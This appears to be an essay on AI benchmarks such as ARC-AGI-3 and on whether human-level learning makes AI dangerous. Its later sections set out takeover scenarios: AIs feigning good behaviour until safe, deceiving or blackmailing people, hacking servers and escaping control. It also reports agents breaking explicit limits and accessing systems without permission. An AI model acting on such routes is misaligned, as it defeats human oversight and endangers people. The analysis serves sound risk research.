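AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-2 at first but soon improved. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent.

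Practice on similar puzzles may account for part of this rise. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and then train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. Its evidence includes a solution in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. The ARC files use those numbers for those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any numbers for colours. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC data, but it doesn't show how much the training raised its score.

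Practicing on millions of rules about bars and squares gives a learner a bias tailored to the test. It has little left to infer beyond which kind of rule applies, so its score overstates how well it would do on other kinds of problems.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to discover this by trying things, then use what she has learned on harder levels. The games contain no letters or numbers, and no conventions such as green for "go".

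The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. This is a practical measure related to Kolmogorov complexity. Two games with a short joint solution share a rule, which a learner could carry over from one to the other. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones.

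Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it. The claim that humans solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game. The average participant would probably have scored less, since in many games several of the ten did not finish.

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers wrote that they hoped to make the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and machines learn. For each level, they take the median number of actions among the people who completed it, divide it by the machine's number of actions, and square the result. A machine that needs 100 actions where people need 10 scores 1 per cent for that level, and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. Later levels count for more, so a machine that matches the human median on the first three levels of a five-level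 game and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at the March release, 0.50 per cent. The organisers stop a machine once it has used five times the human number of actions, so it earns at least about 4 per cent on any level it completes. Opus 4.6 therefore finished at most about an eighth of the levels, by weight. Its main problem was failing to work out the games at all, rather than working them out slowly.

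### Two harnesses and two kinds of memory

Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same private games because of the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it moves.

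| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Under the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and carries forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the record when it grows too long. The standard score therefore measures both rule-finding and note-taking, while the adapter score reflects rule-finding with the help of OpenAI's own memory system.

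The human participants kept their memories throughout, so the adapter matches their playing conditions more closely. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same interface, and because the organisation thinks a future AGI should be able to win without special memory features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses makes progress look faster than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness. Sol had also done much better with its reasoning preserved. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), it completed all six levels of a game that way, when no leading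 model had got past the first.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a harsher criticism, that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Hints from people can raise a score. With a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few public games, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0 on another. The researchers had supplied a bias that suited only some games. The Provider Adapter, as ARC Prize describes it, provides a better memory, not advice about how to play. OpenAI could still have trained Astra on imitation games, though the differences between the private and public games make such training less useful.

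### Moves, words and the cost of learning

Astra, run at maximum effort through the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of the levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. People might be able to use fewer actions than the baseline suggests, because participants earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for solving it in few moves. But the baseline is the median for only the people who completed the level, so Astra was compared with a successful group.

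The count includes actions in the game but not the computation between them. That is reasonable for a test of induction, since new evidence comes from actions, but it means the count doesn't reflect expense. The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas a human participant cost about $13 for each game attempted, before bonuses.

Experience before the test matters too. A person who read 300 words a minute, sixteen hours a day, for seventy years would get through about 7.4 billion words. A language model that trains on two trillion tokens, very roughly 1.5 trillion words, takes in about 200 times as much text. This comparison leaves out what people learn from sights, sounds and touch, and the biases they inherit from evolution. Still, it suggests that today's language models need far more text than people do to become good at learning new things.

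A few programs can solve some ARC puzzles with almost no earlier experience. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, a neural network that has no pretraining and learns from one puzzle at a time by looking for a short description of it. It solves between about 20 and 34 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and about 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Another winner, the Tiny Recursive Model, has only about 7 million parameters and solves about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. A program with a bias towards simplicity can therefore solve some of these puzzles without training on a large body of text, but neither program comes close to the best large models on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test.

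To someone giving a trained system a new task, how much more experience it needs matters more than how much data it has already used. The amount of earlier data matters in fields where little is available for training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argued in March 2026 that reasoning models could automate work only in fields that their training covered well and where every answer could be checked exactly. It said that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge of a field in this way. Astra's later success in unfamiliar games weakens the claim about training coverage but not the claim about exact checks, because a game shows unmistakably when a level is complete.

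### Uneven abilities

If machines had a single learning ability that worked equally well everywhere, their scores on different tests should rise together. GPT-5.6 Sol, however, scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 7.8 per cent on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, although the same organisation designed both to measure how well a system learns something new. The low score puzzled OpenAI, which said the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. The score tripled when the model kept its reasoning between moves, so some of the gap came from how the organisers ran the test.

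The leading models of late 2026 also have different strengths. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 59 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for Astra. But it came first on only four of the index's nine tests, and several models with lower totals did better at knowledge work. Abilities can rise together from one model to the next, as Scott Alexander noted of GPT-3 and GPT-4, but the leading models can still differ in what they do best. The total does not show this, because very different sets of scores can have the same average.

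*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, treats such unevenness as normal for AI. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because a machine may far exceed people at one task and fail at another that almost anyone could do. Image classifiers, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment which found that the classifiers were responding consistently to features that people cannot see, although critics take the errors as proof that the classifiers have learned nothing real. They add that people have blind spots too, and that nobody treats optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

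They argue that neither one bizarre failure nor one excellent score is enough to show whether a system has broad ability. They also reject the idea of a single scale on which machines approach the human level, because any such scale must weight different goals and environments, and equally reasonable weights would put the same system in very different places.

That objection weakens judgments about intelligence as a whole more than it weakens comparisons on a specified kind of problem, such as how many moves a player needs to learn a new game. It also means that Astra could be better than most people at learning such games and worse at learning other things.

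### Research with no answer to check

Research is a harder test of induction, because a researcher has to decide what evidence to collect and when it justifies a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents could not look up the findings, because the papers were not public. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credits, and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

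The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Several of the faults were failures of induction. The agents proposed hypotheses similar to the human authors', then discarded them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They presented negative results as substantial findings that their tests were too weak to support. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and made no major changes of course after that.

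Other faults were more about managing the work. Both agents left more than half their model budget unspent and broke explicit limits on length. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. When the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same faults appeared.

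Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accepted those risks because anonymous conference review is so erratic. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The reviewers held the AI's papers to the standard of experts who had spent months on their questions, and most people could not meet that standard in six days or at all. The rejections are therefore evidence that the AI falls short of good researchers, but not that it falls short of people in general.

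The agents in that study were also older than Astra, so the success in the games and the failure at research came from different systems. The tasks also differ in ways that affect learning. In ARC-AGI-3, the rules never change, each action has an immediate result, and a level ends when the player wins. In a research project, weeks may pass without any sign that the central idea is wrong. ARC Prize likewise cautions that its games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI. Astra's results are strong evidence that a machine can match people at inferring the rules of small, unfamiliar games from limited experience. To show human-level induction across the problems people face, a machine would also have to learn well when nobody has defined success in advance and the evidence comes in slowly.

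## Whether human-level induction is enough to make AI dangerous

Suppose engineers built a machine that learned from experience as well as people do on all the problems people face. According to step 4 of the argument against the danger, it would be harmless, because it would still not outperform other learners over all possible problems. The standard reply is that it could still be dangerous, because competence on the problems of the actual world may be enough. The reply is right that a machine's performance on patternless problems has no bearing on how much harm it can do. But nearly everyone has human-level induction and hardly anyone threatens civilisation, so human-level induction alone cannot make a machine dangerous.

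### What danger requires

An AI can do great harm only if it is competent enough, has a goal or a user that leads it to cause harm, has access to the world, and faces defences too weak to stop it.

Induction is only part of the competence needed to do harm. A customer who has learned by induction which of a bakery's loaves make people ill is no danger to her town. To poison it, she would also have to want to, know how to bake, get into the kitchen, and get the loaves past the baker and the food inspectors.

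The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar division when it discusses loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI. It considers both whether the AI has a range of advanced capabilities and whether its environment allows it to use them. The listed capabilities include deception, defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, and an AI's ability to create and maintain copies of itself. Induction helps with deception, since a deceiver has to predict what others will believe, but a good predictor may never try to deceive anyone.

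Competence does not determine goals. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Steven Byrnes points out that a learning algorithm can pursue almost any objective. The game-playing program AlphaZero learns chess if its designers reward it for winning at chess, but with a different reward it would learn suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces. Byrnes infers that a machine that learned like a brain would not share the human inclination towards friendship or obeying norms unless it also had human-like objectives.

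A harmless goal can still lead to harm. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants to invent a better solar cell. It works out that it needs more computing power, that computing power costs money, and that it could steal the money. Richards worries more about people misusing AI. Byrnes agrees that misuse is a serious problem but denies that it makes the first problem less serious, just as deaths from heart disease today are no reason to ignore rising sea levels. Either problem would satisfy the condition about goals and users.

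Whether defences are strong enough depends on what they have to stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses this as a gap, *G* = *C*<sub>AI</sub> − *C*<sub>control</sub>. *C*<sub>AI</sub> is what AI systems can do that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub> is the combined ability of developers, governments and others to monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. The gap grows whenever AI improves faster than control, but the paper adds that a growing gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate. If capability rose from 10 to 30 on some scale while control rose from 50 to 60, the gap would grow from −40 to −30, but control would still be ahead. Nobody has such a scale, so the formula cannot produce a forecast.

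The four conditions are not independent, because a competent system may be able to bring about the other three. If it can find security flaws, it can get access that nobody gave it, and if it is persuasive, it can recruit users. Much of the disagreement about danger is over how much a competent system can achieve this way.

### The same mind at a higher speed

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom described ways a system could exceed human intelligence without thinking any better than a person. A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing mind or group.

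Hall predicted that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software on equally expensive hardware would run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could then read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, write a book in two or three hours, and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

Some of these figures are too generous. A thousandth of a 40-year career is indeed about two weeks. But at 300 words a minute, a person needs about four and a half hours to read an 80,000-word book, so a machine a thousand times faster would need 16 seconds. A thousandfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every year. If it doubled every two years, the gain would be 32-fold.

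Byrnes estimates a hundredfold gain in a different way. Silicon chips are about ten million times faster than the brain. A machine could therefore be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing a task among parallel processors and still think 100 times as fast.

Greater speed would not change the machine's score in the no-free-lunch theorem. A customer who predicts the eleventh loaf in a millisecond is right about the same loaves as one who takes an hour to make the same prediction. Her average over all possible problems is still one half, and a million copies of her would each have the same average. The theorem therefore does not rule out a machine that is faster or more numerous than people, since such a machine does not have to beat them on all possible problems.

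Hall was not alarmed. In 2007 he thought that only the world's top ten or so supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and that the software would take years to write. He expected the first such AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. His forecast about programming now looks wrong, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two research projects without help. Hall also noted that people take about a decade to become expert in a field. By his own figures, a machine running at a thousand times human speed would need less than four days, if it could learn the field by reading and thinking alone.

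### Hundreds of millions of copies

Training a human expert takes decades and produces one expert, but a trained program can be copied in moments. Byrnes imagines a machine with von Neumann's abilities and the goal of building a factory. While it runs chemical simulations, one copy could hire staff and another could look for land.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an AI there might be. He assumes that a developer builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

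1. Training the AI takes 10³⁰ calculations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years.
4. It could equally run 300 million copies for one year each.

By his estimates, this is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware and look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had.

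The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation needed for training to the computation needed to run each copy, and nobody knows what that ratio will be. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that running a copy would take about a tenth of the computation in her central estimate. With her estimate for running and the same training run, there would be about 30 million copies. He says that using her central estimates for both training and running would give more copies than his own figures, because training would also take more computation. But recent systems can be expensive to run. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, cost many times more per game than a human participant did. If running a copy took 1,000 times as much computation as Karnofsky assumed, there would be 300,000 copies.

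*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post about the essay, finds a takeover plausible but doubts that the conclusion depends on such large numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also uses a smaller number. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If thinking simply added up, a million such copies would do as much of it as 10 million to 100 million people.

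A large group of AIs may be less capable than its size suggests. In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who had coordinated their moves in an online forum. He concludes that humans often combine their efforts inefficiently, probably because speech carries so little information. He uses the game to argue that one strong mind can beat a crowd, but the game also counts against Karnofsky's use of population figures, unless AIs can coordinate much better than people do.

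Another weakness of identical copies is that they share an inductive bias, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a million of them may be no better than one at noticing that an assumption is wrong. Hall's scientific community succeeds because its members have different biases. Byrnes answers that the team need not consist of clones. If the von Neumann machine could not write good advertisements, it could train another AI with the talents of a great advertising writer. This would reduce the problem, although the first machine would still have to recognise that it needed help.

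### Whether numbers would be enough to win

Karnofsky thinks that a population of this size could defeat humanity even if none of its members were cleverer than a person. He compares it to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He leaves aside whether AIs would want to do this and assumes that they coordinate against people.

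Karnofsky argues that switching off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they would behave well until they had somewhere safe to run. They could pay, deceive or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them. They could also exploit security flaws in a company's computers, so that its staff saw them working on profitable projects while they worked on their own plans. From a safe base, they could make money, develop weapons and recruit more allies.

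Limiting the number of AIs might not help for long. Suppose people ran human-level AI on only a tiny part of the world's computers, a situation that the researcher Carl Shulman, quoted by Karnofsky, describes as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single AI that escaped could hack into servers, make a few copies of itself and start earning money to rent more servers.

Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, so no single group of AIs could dominate. Karnofsky accepts that this answers many horror stories about AI, but replies that it fails if AIs on different sides cooperate against people, because the relevant comparison is then between the total strength of AIs and that of humans. This reply depends heavily on his starting assumption. AIs built by rival companies for different purposes might have no more reason to cooperate than rival armies do.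 Cooperation would be more plausible if the AIs shared a design or had learned similar goals.

Karnofsky therefore makes a strong case that human-level competence could be enough, given the assumption about goals, but he does not show how likely that assumption is. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, finds another gap in such arguments. Most are meant to show that AI systems could seize vast power, but a further argument is needed to show that humans would end up with none. Karnofsky offers only a short one, that by default the AIs would run the world according to goals that might have nothing to do with human values.

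### Whether surroundings hold intelligence back

In his 2017 essay, Chollet argued that better brains would achieve little because people's surroundings already limit what they can do. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago never learned to read, met few intellectual challenges, and probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words. Chollet thinks modern people are only somewhat better off. He argues that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in today's world, would probably develop no greater abilities than a clever person. Otherwise, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving the major outstanding problems.

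Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's essay that human geniuses are too similar to other people to support this conclusion. Einstein did not have a brain 100 times the normal size, or one that ran 10,000 times faster, so his career does not show what such a brain could do. Similarly, nobody could have inferred from the limits of the cleverest chimpanzees that humans would never walk on the Moon.

The need for culture may also be less of an obstacle to a machine than to a person. Chollet cites children who grew up outside human society. Yudkowsky replies that children have nearly always grown up among other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could manage alone. Today's language models, unlike the children in Chollet's example, learn from an enormous written record of human culture.

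Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but denies that it must need much. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed everything people had learned about the game. But Go is an unusually favourable case. Programmers know the rules exactly, so a computer can play millions of games without waiting for events in the outside world. Nobody can simulate a new drug's effects on patients well enough to do without a trial, so even a faster thinker would have to wait for the results.

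Waiting for the outside world limits how much faster thinking can speed up a project. Suppose a person spends a fraction *w* of a project's time waiting and the rest thinking. A machine that thinks *s* times as fast finishes the project 1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*) times as fast. The table shows this speedup for several thinking speeds.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Thinking 1,000 times as fast |
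|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 |

Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, progress in AI might speed up only 50 times, because their experiments would still take computer time. If everything but the waiting sped up 1,000 times, his guess would imply that researchers now spend less than 2 per cent of their working time waiting for experiments. If the true share were 10 per cent, even unlimited thinking speed would make progress only ten times as fast.

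Chollet is therefore right about projects that depend on slow experiments. A machine could reduce the delay by running many experiments at once, if it had enough laboratories, or by choosing more informative experiments. But his argument is weak for work done almost entirely on computers, such as writing software or breaking into a network. Even where the bottleneck is real, it only limits how fast the danger could grow. A machine only twice as productive as a human weapons laboratory would still be a serious worry.

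### Capability and power

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that capability is not enough to make AI dangerous. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, while a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI (summarised in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

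Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Before a new capability can affect society, developers have to turn it into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Each stage takes time. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although failing to modernise is very costly. An AI could not remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this would require no scientific breakthrough.

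The distinction between capability and power is sound. Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains, as one common definition has it, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But Stalin was dangerous mainly because of his position and the millions of people who carried out his orders.

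But people can give an AI such a position. Karnofsky expects them to put huge numbers of AIs to work throughout the economy, and perhaps to put them in charge of robots and weapons, because it would be profitable. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, also expects the profit motive and competition between the United States and China to speed up adoption. If so, the AIs would not have to seize most of their power.

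The obstacles to adoption also slow harmful uses less than beneficial ones. A hospital needs approval, training and insurance before it can rely on an AI, but a criminal can use one to try to break into the hospital's computers without any of these. During safety tests in 2026, AI agents at leading developers accessed outside computer systems without permission, which counts against the claim that risks arise only at deployment. It doesn't refute the view that outside limits matter, since better isolation might have stopped the agents.

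*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, accepts that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is in practice and that organisations adopt it slowly, especially where safety is critical. It still concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact, because AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a further argument that does not depend on slow adoption. They argue that human ability depends on tools, including AI, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people who have AI of their own. They think few real tasks are like chess, where sheer computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They predict, for example, that AI will not do much better than trained teams with simple tools at forecasting elections and other political events, because such teams already come close to the limit of what anyone can predict.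 Scott Alexander replies that evolution on the African savanna did not select people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they meant people aided by training, data and tools, and that improvements in these keep increasing what people can do.

The two sides of the debate disagree about whether people defending themselves against AI could rely on AIs of their own. If they could, faster and more numerous AIs would strengthen both attackers and defenders, and the outcome would depend on whether attack or defence is easier. Karnofsky's scenario requires the defenders' AIs to fail them or change sides. Neither possibility depends on how well the AIs perform over all possible problems.

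### Whether the danger needs human breadth

So far we have assumed a machine with the full range of human learning ability, but an AI may not need that to be dangerous. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, more limited systems can also be hard to control if there are enough of them or if they influence important decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. Passive loss of control does not require an AI that can plan a takeover.

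*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further, arguing that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and that this has been possible for a long time. But it points out that control exists at different levels, and that people can lose it at a less important level without losing it higher up. If a company's scheduling software goes wrong, the company loses control of its timetable, but its managers can still switch the software off. Examples like this show that modest systems can cause harm, but not that they could cause a catastrophe.

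Computer attacks are stronger evidence that a catastrophe might not require abilities as broad as a human's. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. The attack required a long chain of correct decisions, but all in one field. The model has broad abilities, so the result does not prove that a narrow system could do the same. Still, being bad at unrelated tasks would not make an attacker less dangerous to a real network.

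The testers supplied two of the four conditions by setting the goal and giving the model access, so the result is evidence about the model's competence. How the model would do against an alert security team also depends on the defences.

The evidence from biology is less worrying so far. A randomised trial with 153 participants found no significant benefit from AI for novices doing laboratory work. Such work requires manual skill and patience with experiments that fail for unclear reasons, and a chatbot can supply neither. It is also slow, because cells and viruses take time to grow.

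In the network test, however, the AI did the whole job itself, whereas in the trial it advised people who did the job. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are much less capable than those of late 2026. And a finding of no significant benefit does not rule out a moderate one. If one in ten novices would succeed without AI and the trial had two equal groups, AI would have to raise the success rate to about 27 per cent for the trial to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit.

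The comparison suggests that how much learning ability an AI needs to cause serious harm depends on the kind of harm. Competence in a single field may be enough when the AI can act directly and see the results at once. If a person has to do the physical work, much depends on that person's skills. A trained virologist already has the manual skills that novices lack and might benefit from very different advice, and a trial with novices could not measure that benefit.
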